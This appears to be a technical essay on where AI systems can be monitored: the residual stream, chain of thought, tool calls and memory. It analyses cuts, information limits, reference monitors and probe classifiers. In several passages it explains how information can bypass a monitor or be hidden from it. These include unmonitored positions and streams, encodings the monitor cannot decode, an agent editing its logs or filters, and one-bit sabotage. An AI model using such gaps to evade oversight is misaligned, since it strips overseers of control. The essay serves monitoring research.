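# Choke points for monitoring AI systems: residual stream, chain of thought, tool calls and memory

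## What a choke point is and what it would have to guarantee

In AI monitoring, a choke point is a part of a system through which all information of a given kind supposedly has to pass before it can affect a decision or an action. Modern AI systems are too large for anyone to inspect everywhere, but if everything that matters crosses one place, a monitor can watch that place and ignore the rest. A monitor is a person, program or model that inspects a system's internals, text or actions and flags or blocks some of them. Researchers and engineers have proposed four choke points in systems built on large language models: the residual stream, a running vector of numbers inside the model; the chain of thought, the text the model writes for itself while it reasons; the tool-call interface, through which it calls outside software; and memory, where it keeps notes between sessions.

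Discussions of choke points often conflate the claim that information passes a point with the claim that somebody watching the point can tell what that information means. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) distinguish the two in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. They argue that sufficiently long reasoning in today's models must go through written text, but add that this does not guarantee that anyone can understand the text.

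### How a language model produces text

Nearly all leading language models are transformers, a neural-network design from 2017. A transformer works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed list called the vocabulary. The model first converts each token into a vector, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen.

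*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes two steps in each layer. First, the attention block compares the vector at the current position in the text with those at earlier positions, gives each position a weight, and adds a weighted mixture of information from those positions to the current vector. The feed-forward block then computes something from the current vector alone and adds that result as well. Because both blocks add to the vector and never replace it, the vector at each position is a running total, which researchers call the residual stream.

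After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and a sampler draws one token according to those probabilities. Each run through the layers is called a forward pass and yields one new token, which becomes the input at the next position when the model runs again. *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025) formally defines this loop by setting the input at position i to the output at position i − 1. Many current models use the same loop to write a long text for their own use, called the chain of thought, before they answer or act.

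To avoid reprocessing the whole text for every new token, the system saves, at each layer, the intermediate results that attention will need from earlier positions. These saved results are called the key-value cache. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (Zhu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes the cache as a pair of matrices per layer that grow with the length of the text.

Two things pass from one step to the next, the sampled token and the cache. The token enters at the bottom of the stack. The cache is available at every layer, but later steps can use what a layer computed at an earlier position only in higher layers, as Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) explain in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*. Information from the top of the stack can therefore return to the bottom only through the token. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) describes sampling as a collapse in which one word survives and the rest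 of what the vector represented is lost. That is true of the top-layer vector, but Wang and colleagues point out that the lower layers' results remain in the cache, fixed at the depth where the model computed them.

### From a model to an agent

A language model only produces tokens. To delete a file, it needs another program to act on those tokens. An agent is a model running in a loop with such a program. The program gives the model a task and a list of tools. To use a tool, the model writes a tool call, which is a structured request, for example to run a command or fetch a web page. The program carries out the request and appends the result to the text, and the model continues writing from there.

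When the session ends, the program normally discards the text and the cache. Anything needed later goes into a memory store, which is a file, database or other record that the agent writes to in one session and loads in a later one.

### Cuts

Whether a place is a choke point depends on the paths information can take, which can be drawn as an information-flow graph. The graph has a dot for every place where information can sit, and an arrow from one dot to another wherever the first can directly influence the second. A cut is a set of dots such that every path from the inputs to the decision goes through at least one of them.

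Take a toy transformer with two layers that has received two tokens, A and B, and is about to choose a third. Call the residual stream at A's position a0 at the bottom and a1 after the first layer. At B's position there are b0, b1 and, after the second layer, b2. The arrows are as follows:

- a0 → a1 and b0 → b1 → b2, because the stream at each position continues upward;
- a0 → b1 and a1 → b2, because attention at B's position looks back at A's;
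- b2 → decision, because the model picks the next token from the last vector at the last position.

The dot b2 is a cut by itself, but it comes only after all the layers have run. The dot b1, which is the stream at the current position halfway up, is not a cut, because information about A can travel from a0 to a1 to b2 without passing through it. Neither is a1, because B's own information goes from b0 to b1 to b2. But the only arrows into b2 come from a1 and b1, so these two dots together form a cut, and a monitor that watches both covers every path. In a real model with ten thousand tokens of text, the corresponding halfway cut has ten thousand members.

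The step from one generated token to the next has the same structure. The sampled token and the cache together form a cut, but neither is one alone, because information can bypass the token through the cache, and the cache does not yet contain the new token. They would no longer form a cut if anything else passed directly from one step to the next. Wang and colleagues built a model in which the top-layer vector also feeds into the next step, so the token and the cache do not suffice.

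A completeness guarantee is an argument from a system's design that nothing relevant reaches the decision or action without crossing the monitored point. The argument shows that certain dots form a cut in a drawing of the system. Its weak spot is that the mathematics cannot establish whether the drawing has an arrow for every connection in the actual system.

### What follows if everything passes through

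Suppose the monitored set really is a cut. Information theory then has a precise statement of what follows. The mutual information of two quantities X and Y, written I(X;Y), is the number of bits one learns about X, on average, from seeing Y. It is zero when the two are independent. The data processing inequality says that if X affects Y only through C, then

I(X;Y) ≤ I(X;C).

Here X can be any fact about the inputs, C is the set of values at the cut, and Y is the decision. "Only through C" means that someone who knows C could not predict Y any better by also learning X.

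We can prove this by calculating how much C and Y jointly reveal about X in two orders. Starting with C gives I(X;C), and Y then adds nothing, by assumption. Starting with Y gives I(X;Y), and C then adds zero or more. Both orders give the same total, so I(X;Y) cannot be larger than I(X;C).

A choke point lets a monitor rule out an influence on a decision without understanding the computation that comes afterwards. For example, if the values at the choke point carry no trace of whether a job applicant's file mentions an illness, the hiring decision cannot depend on that fact.

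However, the condition must hold for all the inputs, not only for the secret being monitored. Let X be a secret bit and K a fair random bit independent of X, and let C be 0 when they agree and 1 when they differ. C is then a fair coin toss whatever X is, so I(X;C) is zero, but any later part of the system that sees both C and K can recover X. This doesn't violate the inequality, because K reaches the decision by a path that avoids C, which makes C a cut for X but not for K. A monitor at one position of the residual stream could miss information in the same way, because attention can later fetch something from another position.

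Mutual information can also mislead because it is an average. Suppose a model behaves badly only when a certain phrase appears, and the phrase appears in one prompt out of a million. Even if C always revealed whether the phrase was present, it would carry only about 0.00002 bits of information about it. Someone who ruled out monitoring C because that number is so small could miss the bad behavior the monitor is meant to catch.

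Even where the inequality applies in full, it does not guarantee that the monitor can extract X from C. Mutual information measures what an ideal observer could recover with knowledge of the code and unlimited computing power, and the later layers of a model may in effect have learned a code that no monitor has. The inequality also does not guarantee that the decision already exists at C, since all the premises can be present there before the system has computed the conclusion.

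### The prompt as a perfect and nearly useless cut

The prompt is the text a model receives before it starts writing. With fixed weights and a known random seed, it determines everything the model does until a user or a tool supplies something new, so nothing the model does in that time bypasses it. A forward pass is deterministic. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) notes that randomness enters only when the sampler picks a token, and that there is none if the sampler always takes the likeliest token or uses a fixed seed.

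But reading the prompt does not reveal what the model will do. Someone who reads a request to look for flaws in a program cannot tell from it which flaws the model will report, or whether it will keep quiet about one.

Reading the prompt more carefully cannot close this gap in general. *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (2025) shows that a transformer of fixed size can carry out any computation a computer can, if its context window can grow. No general procedure can determine from the input what such a system will eventually do, or even whether it will stop. Released models have a maximum context length, so their behavior can in principle be determined, but the only reliable way to do so may be to run them. A monitor could run a copy of the model with the same random seed, but it would then be inspecting the output rather than the prompt.

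In a standard transformer, the full transcript at any moment, including the chain of thought, is also a cut for everything the model does next, because the key-value cache is a function of the tokens so far. This follows from the architecture alone, so it does not show that the text contains the model's reasons in a form anyone could recognise.

### How much fits through

Choke points also differ in how much information they can carry. A choice among N equally likely options carries log₂ N bits, so one token from a vocabulary of 131,072 (2¹⁷) carries at most 17 bits. A vector of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each can hold 65,536 bits, about 3,855 times as much.

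A real model has these dimensions. *Ministral 3* (2026) describes a family of open models whose 8-billion-parameter version has vectors of 4,096 numbers, and *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization* (2026) lists the family's vocabulary as 131,072 tokens. Zhu and colleagues make the same comparison with a smaller vector of 2,560 numbers and get about 15 bits for a token against 40,960 for the vector.

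Both figures are upper bounds, and the one for vectors is very loose. *Tools Need Not Speak in Text* (2026) gives the capacity of a vector as the number of effective coordinates times log₂ B, where B is the number of reliably distinguishable values per coordinate. A vector reaches the full 65,536 bits only if all 4,096 coordinates are effective and all 65,536 possible values of each are reliably distinguishable.

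In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) tested how much a vector can hold in practice. They froze a language model, placed one adjustable vector in front of a text, and tuned the vector until the model predicted the text's tokens with at least 99% accuracy. With Llama-3.1-8B, whose vectors also have 4,096 numbers, a single vector was enough for texts of up to 1,568 tokens. The model could have guessed much of any ordinary text without the vector, so the researchers also measured how much uncertainty the vector itself removed. On passages from books, this was about 4,900 bits on average, which is roughly 7% of the ceiling and nearly 290 times what one token can carry.

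These vectors were packed on purpose, by a separate optimisation for each text. In ordinary use, they are also limited by the input. A standard transformer computes the vector at each position only from the tokens up to that position, so the vector cannot contain more information than those tokens did. At 17 bits per token, it would take 3,856 tokens to fill 65,536 bits. *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) estimated the information in the vectors of Llama 3.2-1B over 262,144 sample sentences. Consistent with this limit, it found that the information rose with the number of preceding tokens and then levelled off, later in the deeper layers than in the shallow ones.

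A narrow choke point gives a monitor less to record and search, but it does not protect against concealment, because the information most worth hiding can be very small. The choice between carrying out an instruction and quietly sabotaging it takes only one bit, while a 500-token page of written reasoning can hold up to 8,500 bits.

### The reference monitor

Computer security faced a similar problem in the early 1970s, when the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer and write their own programs on it. Existing defences kept outsiders off the machine but did little to stop an authorised user's program from reading other people's files. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) presented an expert panel's answer. Its central idea was the reference monitor, which checks every reference by any program to any data, program or device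 against a list of what the user may do. The study presented this list as a table, with users and programs down the side, files and devices along the top, and permissions such as "read" or "write" in the cells.

The mechanism that does the checking had to meet three requirements:

1. It must be tamper-proof.
2. It must always be invoked. If some group of programs escapes the check, those programs become part of the security machinery and have to meet the same standards.
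3. It must be small enough for analysts to examine and test it completely. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2*, put this more bluntly: it must be capable of being proved correct.

Security engineers know the second requirement as complete mediation.

The study then compared an existing system, GCOS III running on a Honeywell 635, with the list. The hardware confined each user's program to its own stretch of memory, which made it a reference monitor of a sort. But programs had to call the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with the memory check suspended, so the check was not always invoked. If the operating system itself is counted as the monitor, it was 200,000 to 300,000 instructions long, too large for anyone to verify, and it was not tamperproof, since several teams had already broken in.

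Anderson had little faith in break-in exercises as evidence of safety. Every known attempt had succeeded, but even if a team had failed, he argued, the owners could have concluded only that the security of their system was unknown. A completeness guarantee is valuable because it rests on how the system works, whereas a clean test record depends on who did the testing and how hard they tried. Anderson's guarantee still assumed that the system correctly identifies its users, that nobody gets at the hardware or the communication lines, and that the hardware works.

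Designers of AI agents have adopted the idea almost word for word. *AEGIS Reference Monitor Model* (Tannenbaum, 2026) restates the three requirements for actions that an AI system proposes. A design on the website of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, includes a "Tool-Gateway Chokepoint" for every contact with an outside service, database or file.

The analogy is weaker for the other places. Anderson's mechanism compared a request with a table and did not have to interpret the file that the user wanted to open. A monitor for a model's reasoning or internal vectors has to interpret them, and the three requirements don't cover interpretation. According to Korbak and colleagues, early work on reading chains of thought mostly used less capable language models as monitors. Such a monitor may work well, but nobody can prove it correct, so it would also fail Anderson's third requirement.

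### Four questions

Four questions follow for any proposed choke point.

A monitored point has coverage if no relevant path goes around it. Whether it does depends on which paths count as relevant. For example, a gateway for tool calls may cover everything an agent does to outside systems but none of what it tells the user in conversation. A claim of coverage can therefore be checked only if it names the kind of information and the kind of decision it applies to.

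A choke point is readable if a monitor can work out what the information there means. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) suggests two ways to judge this. The first is to test whether an observer can answer questions about the model's reasoning from that point alone, preferably with some effort to find questions the observer gets wrong. The second is to ask what training rewarded. Text that a model learned to produce by imitating people has a good chance of meaning what it appears to mean, but that chance falls as training adds other incentives. The first approach leads to a measurable quantity called monitorability, which is how accurately a monitor can predict a stated property of a system's behaviour from the information it is given. A monitor can predict one property well and another badly from the same point.

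Integrity means that the monitored system cannot alter the monitor or the record the monitor reads. In GCOS III the threat was a user's program, while with an agent it is the agent's own ability to act. If an agent can edit its log files or restart the process that filters its requests, monitoring works only as long as the agent doesn't interfere with it.

The last question is how much unseen computation lies between one monitored point and the next. The prompt fails this test because the entire run comes after it. Reading every token does much better, since at most one forward pass separates each token from the next, although the cache lets unseen intermediate results from earlier passes feed into that pass. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure such gaps as opaque serial depth, the length of the longest stretch of step-by-step computation between two points treated as readable. *An Operationalization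 of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) has since refined the measure. Monitoring the residual stream after every layer would shrink each gap to a single layer. In the 8-billion-parameter Ministral 3, which has 34 layers, the monitor would have to process up to 2.2 million bits per token, in a form that no person can read directly.

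## The residual stream as the only path between layers

Each layer of a standard transformer updates the residual stream by adding to it. Write h(l) for the vector at one position after layer l, and h(0) for the vector that represents the token itself. Then

h(l) = h(l−1) + A(l) + F(l).

A(l) is the output of the attention block, whose input is h(l−1) at the current position and all earlier ones. The block contains several heads that run in parallel, and A(l) is the sum of their outputs. F(l) is the output of the feed-forward block, whose input is h(l−1) + A(l) at the current position only.

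Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026) conclude that the residual stream is "the unique channel through which components communicate across layers and ...", counting each attention head and each feed-forward block as a component. They call this proposition residual stream primacy in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed*, their survey of methods for measuring how unsure a language model is.

The proposition assumes that every component takes its input from the current stream and that its only output is an addition to the stream. It also assumes a pre-norm design, in which the model rescales the vector just before a component uses it, so the rescaling counts as part of the component. Most current language models meet these assumptions, including mixture-of-experts models, which hold many alternative feed-forward blocks and run only a few for each token. The proof is short because components that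 read only from the stream and write only to it have no other way to communicate.

Each attention head and feed-forward block in a transformer adds only its final result to the residual stream. A head also computes a weight for every earlier position, and a feed-forward block computes thousands of intermediate values, but none of these enter the stream. The stream therefore doesn't contain everything a transformer computes, although people sometimes say it does. It is still enough for monitoring a decision, because an intermediate value can affect later layers only through the result its component adds.

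### Two cuts

For the next-token distribution, the last layer's vector at the last position is a cut by itself. The model computes the distribution by rescaling this vector, multiplying it by a matrix, and converting the resulting scores into probabilities. Everything else in that calculation is fixed, so two runs that end with the same vector give the same distribution, whatever happened in the earlier layers.

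This covers one distribution only, because the sampler's draw and the cache also affect what comes next.

At a middle layer, the cut consists of the vectors at all positions. Let H(l) be the row of these vectors after layer l, and let L be the last layer.

1. Every component in layer l+1 works from H(l), or from what other components in the same layer have just computed from H(l). So H(l) determines H(l+1).
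2. In the same way, H(l+1) determines H(l+2), and so on up to H(L).
3. H(L) includes the last layer's vector at the last position, which determines the distribution.

Someone who knows H(l) and the weights could therefore predict the distribution exactly, without knowing anything else about the prompt or the lower layers.

As the two-token example showed, the cut must include every position, because attention in layer l+1 can move information from any of them directly to the last position. But if a model's attention reaches back only a limited distance, the cut can leave out any position too far back for its information to reach the last position through the higher layers.

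The proof assumes only that attention takes its input from the layer below, so it also holds for recurrent layers, which keep a fixed-size summary of earlier positions and update it with each token. These layers are now common. In *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, Raschka counts 69 of them among the 93 layers of Kimi K3, a large open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Its successor, K3.1 Pro, replaces the other 24 layers with sparse attention, which selects up to 2,048 positions at each step. This does not shrink the cut either, because positions skipped at one step remain available at the next, and there is no way to know in advance which ones a monitor can ignore.

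During generation, the model reads a key vector and a value vector from the cache for each earlier position. The key determines how much weight the position gets, and the value is the information attention passes on. In the layers above l, both are functions of H(l). A monitor that has recorded the layer-l vector at every position since the start of the prompt therefore has everything those layers receive from the layers below. A monitor that starts halfway through a conversation must also read the cache to get the information from earlier positions. At the width of the 8-billion-parameter Ministral 3, recording one layer takes about 8 kilobytes per token, or 82 megabytes for a text of 10,000 tokens.

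### A fact that the last position does not hold

A model small enough to work through by hand shows what a monitor can miss if it watches only the last position. The model receives two words, each either "cat" or "dog", followed by a question mark, and answers whether the words match. Every vector has four numbers:

- the word at this position (+1 for "cat", −1 for "dog", 0 for the question mark);
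- the previous word, initially 0;
- the result of the comparison, initially 0;
- a marker, which is 1 at the question mark and 0 elsewhere.

In layer 1, attention at position 2 copies the word from position 1 into the second slot. The feed-forward block then multiplies the first two slots and adds the product to the third, which becomes +1 if the words match and −1 if they differ. At the question mark, attention reads only its own position, where the word slot is 0, so layer 1 adds nothing.

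In layer 2, attention at the question mark reads from position 2 and copies the third number in that position's vector. The feed-forward block does nothing. The model answers "yes" if the third number in the last vector is +1 and "no" if it is −1.

| Prompt | Position 2 after layer 1 | Position 3 after layer 1 | Position 3 after layer 2 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat cat ? | (1, 1, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1, 1) | yes |
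| dog dog ? | (−1, −1, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1, 1) | yes |
| cat dog ? | (−1, 1, −1, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, −1, 1) | no |
| dog cat ? | (1, −1, −1, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, −1, 1) | no |

After layer 1, the model has compared the words, but the result is stored at position 2. The vector at the question mark is the same in all four cases. If the four prompts are equally likely, that vector carries zero bits about whether the words match, while the answer carries one bit. The data processing inequality would rule this out if all information about the words had to pass through that vector to reach the answer. A better technique for interpreting vectors would not help the monitor, because the vector it reads contains no information about whether the words match.

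With this model's weights, monitoring position 2 after layer 1 would be enough. With other weights, layer 1 could do nothing and layer 2 could fetch both words and compare them at the question mark. Position 2 would then hold only one of the two words. To be guaranteed to work for any weights, a monitor must read all three positions.

### Several streams side by side

Liang and colleagues explicitly exclude some newer designs from their proposition. Developers adopt these designs because they train better models. According to *Attention Residuals* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the running total in a plain stream grows with depth and each layer's contribution becomes increasingly diluted. All the changes below preserve the first cut, since one vector still enters the final calculation of probabilities, but some remove the cut at a middle layer.

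Hyper-connections, a design from 2024, replace the single vector at each position with n vectors, or streams. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives the update as

X(l+1) = B·X(l) + C·F(A·X(l)),

where X(l) is the stack of n streams before layer l and F is what the layer computes. The n weights in A combine the streams into one input of ordinary width. The n weights in C distribute the layer's output among the streams, and the n-by-n matrix B mixes the streams with one another.

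The cut at a middle layer now consists of all n streams at all positions, so a monitor has to record four times as much with four streams as with one.

The combined input that the layer uses, A·X(l), is not a cut, though monitoring it might take less compute. Suppose there are two streams, and some fact appears as +1 in the first and −1 in the second. A layer that weights them equally gets 0, so a monitor of its input can't detect the fact. A later layer that gives the first stream more weight can still use the fact.

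DeepSeek's own version constrains B. In *mHC*, Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025) found that in a 27-billion-parameter model with ordinary hyper-connections, repeated mixing could amplify a signal up to about 3,000 times, which made training unstable. They therefore required that B have no negative entries and that each row and column add up to 1. Mixing then leaves the average of the streams unchanged. The average is still not a cut, because in the example with +1 and −1 it is 0, and the fact lies in the difference between the streams.

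Some released models use this design. DeepSeek has published the weights of DeepSeek-V4, which uses the constrained version, and Raschka also lists a four-stream path in GLM-5.3-Flash. *Motif 3* (2026) describes another four-stream model, which modifies DeepSeek's design but keeps the same constraint on B.

How much a monitor misses by watching only one stream depends on how the model divides information among the streams. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026), by the Qwen team, offers some evidence from Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a model with four streams. The model has no matrix B, so each stream is a separate running total, and the team could trace how much every earlier block contributed to what a later block read. One stream preserved the outputs of early attention blocks across many layers, while the other three mostly held more local information.

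The team also tried letting each block read only the two streams its gates weighted most heavily. This barely affected the model's loss (its error in predicting text) during pretraining, but the model got worse with further training. This is a reason not to drop a stream from monitoring just because it seems unimportant at first.

Developers could also make the streams differ on purpose. *Objective-Specialized Residual Streams in Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) trains different streams toward different objectives. A monitor of one stream might then pick up only the information that serves one objective. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) adapts existing research tools, including activation patching, to the multi-stream case. Activation patching means copying internal values from one run into another to see how the output changes.

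### Layers that read earlier outputs directly

Attention residuals, which Chen and colleagues introduced, change the residual stream more fundamentally. Instead of a running total, each block gets a weighted mixture of everything the earlier blocks produced. If v(0) is the token's initial vector and v(i) is the output of the i-th block, counting attention and feed-forward blocks separately, the input to block k is

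a(k) = α(k,0)·v(0) + α(k,1)·v(1) + … + α(k,k−1)·v(k−1).

The weights α are positive and add up to 1. The model computes them by comparing a learned query for block k with each earlier output, so they can differ from token to token.

*Multi-Head Attention Residuals* (2026) points out that in a plain residual stream, information from layer 3 reaches layer 30 only if it survives every addition in between. With attention residuals, layer 30 can read layer 3's output directly. Layer 10 might give that output almost no weight, so a monitor of layer 10's input would find almost no trace of information that later dominates layer 30's input.

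In the full version, the cut just before block k therefore consists of the initial vector and the outputs of all k−1 earlier blocks, at every position. A model with 34 layers has 68 blocks, so the cut after the last block contains 69 vectors per position.

Storing that many vectors also takes a lot of memory for the developer, so a version that uses less groups the network's blocks and adds up the outputs within each group. According to *Depth Memory* (2026), each layer draws on the initial vector, the totals of the completed groups and the partial total of the current group. The cut consists of those vectors at every position. Raschka, in *Attention Residuals*, reports that the large experiments used about eight groups, so there are at most about nine vectors per position: the initial one, seven completed totals and one partial total. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a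 model whose groups each span four transformer layers.

Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, also uses this design. The launch announcement by Kimi (2026) lists attention residuals as one of the model's two main architectural changes, and Moonshot published the weights on July 27, 2026. However, a model's name or family doesn't reliably indicate how its layers are connected. Moonshot also tested attention residuals on its Kimi Linear architecture, but Raschka notes that the released Kimi Linear model uses ordinary addition. The cut between layers is therefore one vector per position in the released Kimi Linear model and several in the experimental version.

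Developers have a reason to keep moving away from the plain residual stream. In the Qwen team's comparison of 28-layer models, the plain stream ended training with a loss of 1.789, against 1.762 for both full attention residuals and the team's own four-stream design. Raschka puts the overhead of attention residuals at about 4% in training and 2% when the model runs. A monitor designed around one vector per position may therefore fit fewer and fewer new models.

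### Token lookups in the middle layers

Some models feed in information about the token again at later layers. Google's Gemma 3n introduced per-layer embeddings for this purpose. *EmbeddingGemma 2* (2026) describes a model that turns text and other media into vectors and uses the same method. Each layer applies its own projection to the original token vectors, adjusts the result and adds it to the residual stream. *Scaling Embeddings Outperforms Scaling Experts in Language Models* (2026) describes a variant in which each layer looks up a vector for the current token in its own table and multiplies it into the feed-forward block's intermediate values.

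Step 1 of the proof then fails, because H(l+1) depends on the tokens as well as on H(l). In the hiring example, if the vectors halfway through an ordinary transformer's layers contain no trace of the diabetes mentioned in the applicant's file, the decision cannot depend on it. But here, even then, the next layer can look up the word "diabetes" again and put it back into the stream.

A monitor that has the text can easily repair the cut by including the tokens along with H(l). With a vocabulary of 131,072, the tokens add at most 17 bits per position. They are also the most readable part of the cut, since they are just the text the model has received or written.

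The depth of the lookup also matters. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has a single lookup layer, at layer 2, which uses short sequences of tokens to find vectors in tables totaling 51 billion parameters. A monitor at any higher layer reads the four streams after this information has been added, so those streams are enough. DeepSeek-V4 has a less obvious path of the same kind. In its first several layers, a fixed hash function of the token's ID selects which of the alternative feed-forward blocks will run, so the token affects the computation without passing through the stream. Above those layers, the streams at all positions are again a cut.

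### Keys and values shared across layers

To save memory, a model can compute keys and values in one layer and reuse them in a higher one. Suppose layer 10 computes them from H(9) and layer 20 reuses them. A monitor after layer 15 records H(15), but layer 20 also gets information directly from H(9), so a cut there must include both H(15) and the shared keys and values. Below layer 10 and above layer 20, the stream alone is enough. The Qwen team mentions a related design, in which an extra path carries attention values up to later layers. A monitor would have to record what that path carries too.

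Tencent's Hunyuan-Large, an open model from 2024, shares keys and values within pairs of neighboring layers, so information can pass between the two layers outside the residual stream. A monitor can avoid this problem by reading the residual stream between pairs, because no keys or values are shared from one pair to the next.

In sparse attention, a small component called an indexer selects the positions that a layer will attend to, and a design called IndexShare reuses that selection in another layer. The selection contains no values, but it still carries information between layers outside the residual stream. A choice of 2,048 positions out of a million can encode up to about 21,000 bits. The Qwen team tested IndexShare but preferred to compress the indexer's work within each layer, because sharing performed worse on long texts.

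### What the monitor gains

In an ordinary transformer, a monitor that reads the residual stream at every position after any one layer captures everything the lower layers pass to the upper ones, because the equations define no other connection between them. In the newer designs, the monitor has to record more, but anyone with the model's code can list everything it needs to record.

Having only one path between layers also helps an operator who wants to change the computation rather than observe it. If the operator removes a piece of information from the residual stream vectors at every position, higher layers cannot recover it from an untouched copy elsewhere, though they might in a model with per-layer embeddings or with keys and values shared between layers.

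The stream also contains at least as much information as anything computed from it. Liang and colleagues rank four places to observe a model: the outputs of individual components, the stream, the token probabilities and the meaning of the finished text. Each determines the next, and each step loses some information. Adding up the components' outputs, for example, loses the record of which component contributed what. A monitor that records the stream before and after a block can recover the block's total contribution by subtraction, but not how much came from each attention head. Interpreting these vectors is a separate problem, which researchers approach with probes and other tools.

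The proof covers the computation in the equations, but the software that runs a model can also affect the result. When a server processes several users' requests together, tiny differences in rounding can make the result for one request depend on the others. DeepSeek wrote routines for V4 that prevent this, so the same input gives exactly the same numbers regardless of what else is running.

Training changes the weights, and therefore what the vectors mean, but it cannot add a connection that the code does not contain. If training rewards hiding information from a monitor, the model might learn to encode it in a form the monitor cannot decode, or to keep it at token positions the monitor does not check. Within a single forward pass, however, the information can still move from one layer to the next only through the residual stream.

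## Reading the residual stream: probes and translation into text

In an ordinary transformer, a monitor that records the residual stream at every position after one layer has full coverage. A text of 10,000 tokens, with 4,096 numbers per vector, produces about 41 million numbers. The monitor still has to use them to answer a question, such as whether the user wants help with a crime or whether the model is making something up.

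Information in the stream can be present, readable or used. It is present if an ideal observer could recover it from the vectors, readable if an existing tool can recover it, and used if changing it would change what the model does. In the small cat-and-dog model, for example, layer 2 copies only the comparison's result from the second word's vector. The previous word is still present in that vector, and anyone can read it from its slot, but the model no longer uses it.

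### Linear probes

A linear probe is the simplest reader. It multiplies each number in the vector h by a weight, adds up the products, and turns the total into a probability:

p = σ(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d·h_d + b), where σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)).

To train a probe for harmful requests, researchers run the model on many prompts that experts have labelled harmful or harmless, and save the vectors from one layer. Leaving the model unchanged, they adjust the probe's weights w and constant b to reduce the average penalty, which is −log p for a harmful prompt and −log(1 − p) for a harmless one. To score a whole text, the simplest probe averages the weighted sums over all positions and then applies σ. The operator chooses a threshold, and the monitor flags every text that scores above it.

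Probes need little extra computation because the model has already computed the vectors they read. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise conversations that could lead to significant harm. The probes did about as well as medium-sized language models that read the text, and used roughly a millionth of the computation.

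Google has put probes into public versions of Gemini to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe the tests that informed this decision in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. They trained probes on vectors from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash, using only short prompts and conversations. For each design, they trained from 100 random starting points and kept the probe that did best on separate validation data. When setting the thresholds, they counted wrongly flagging an ordinary prompt ten times as heavily as missing an attack. As a baseline, they instructed Gemini 2.5 Flash to classify each prompt.

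| Error on test data | Plain linear probe | Windowed probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts flagged | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 11.41% | 6.71% | 14.09% |
| Long harmless prompts flagged | 0.5% | 1.23% | 0.7% |
| Short attack prompts missed | 13.69% | 8.58% | 8.58% |
| Long attack prompts missed | 99.13% | 3.03% | 6.06% |
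| Attacks over several turns missed | 63.32% | 26.25% | 13.51% |
| Disguised attacks missed | 47.56% | 42.46% | 20.65% |

The plain probe missed nearly every attack in a long prompt because it averages its scores over all the tokens. The long test prompts contained up to about a million tokens, mostly harmless code. If a request of 100 tokens scores +10 at each token and the 900,000 tokens of code around it score −1 each, the average is about −0.999, almost the same as the −1 the code would score alone. The windowed probe, which the researchers selected for further work, first passes each vector through a small neural network. It then computes a weighted average within every stretch of ten tokens and keeps only the highest result, so the surrounding code cannot dilute it.

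Both probes received the vectors from every position at one layer, which is a full cut in an ordinary transformer. One probe missed 99% of long attacks and the other missed 3%. The difference therefore came from how the probes read the vectors rather than where they were attached.

The windowed probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the language model, but it missed about twice as many multi-turn and disguised attacks. Kramár and colleagues also combined the two by having the probe classify the clear cases and pass the uncertain 8% to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination had a lower overall error than either alone, although the error bars were wide.

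Anthropic uses a similar arrangement to block requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a linear probe screens every exchange between user and model. Suspicious exchanges go to a second stage, which combines a probe with a separate language-model classifier. When Anthropic ran the system on live traffic without letting it block anything, it flagged 0.05% of exchanges. In more than 1,700 hours of attempts, no tester found a single attack that got all eight target questions answered in as much detail as an unprotected model would give. These results are for the whole system and don't measure the probe's error rate separately.

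A probe may also respond to something that merely correlates with what it is supposed to detect. *Detecting high stakes interactions with activation probes*, a forum post about McKenzie and colleagues' work, gives the example "I took my food delivery via the emergency exit", which their probe classed as high-stakes.

The probes at Google and Anthropic are built to detect misuse by users. An expert can usually tell from a prompt whether it asks for an attack, so labelled training data is available. Nobody has a comparable set of correct labels for questions such as whether the model intends to deceive, so researchers often have to rely on models they have trained to keep a secret.

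### Sparse autoencoders

A probe answers one question that someone thought of in advance. A sparse autoencoder instead learns, without labels, to break each vector into parts that may correspond to recognisable concepts. It approximates h by

ĥ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_m·d_m.

The vectors d are the same for every input and form a dictionary, usually with many more entries than h has numbers. The values f depend on the input and say how strongly each entry, called a feature, is active. In the basic version, training minimises

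|h − ĥ|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_m), with no f below zero.

The first term penalises reconstruction errors, and the second pushes most features to zero, so that only a few features describe each vector. A person or a language model then reads the texts where a feature is most active and labels the feature, for example as "chocolate in recipes".

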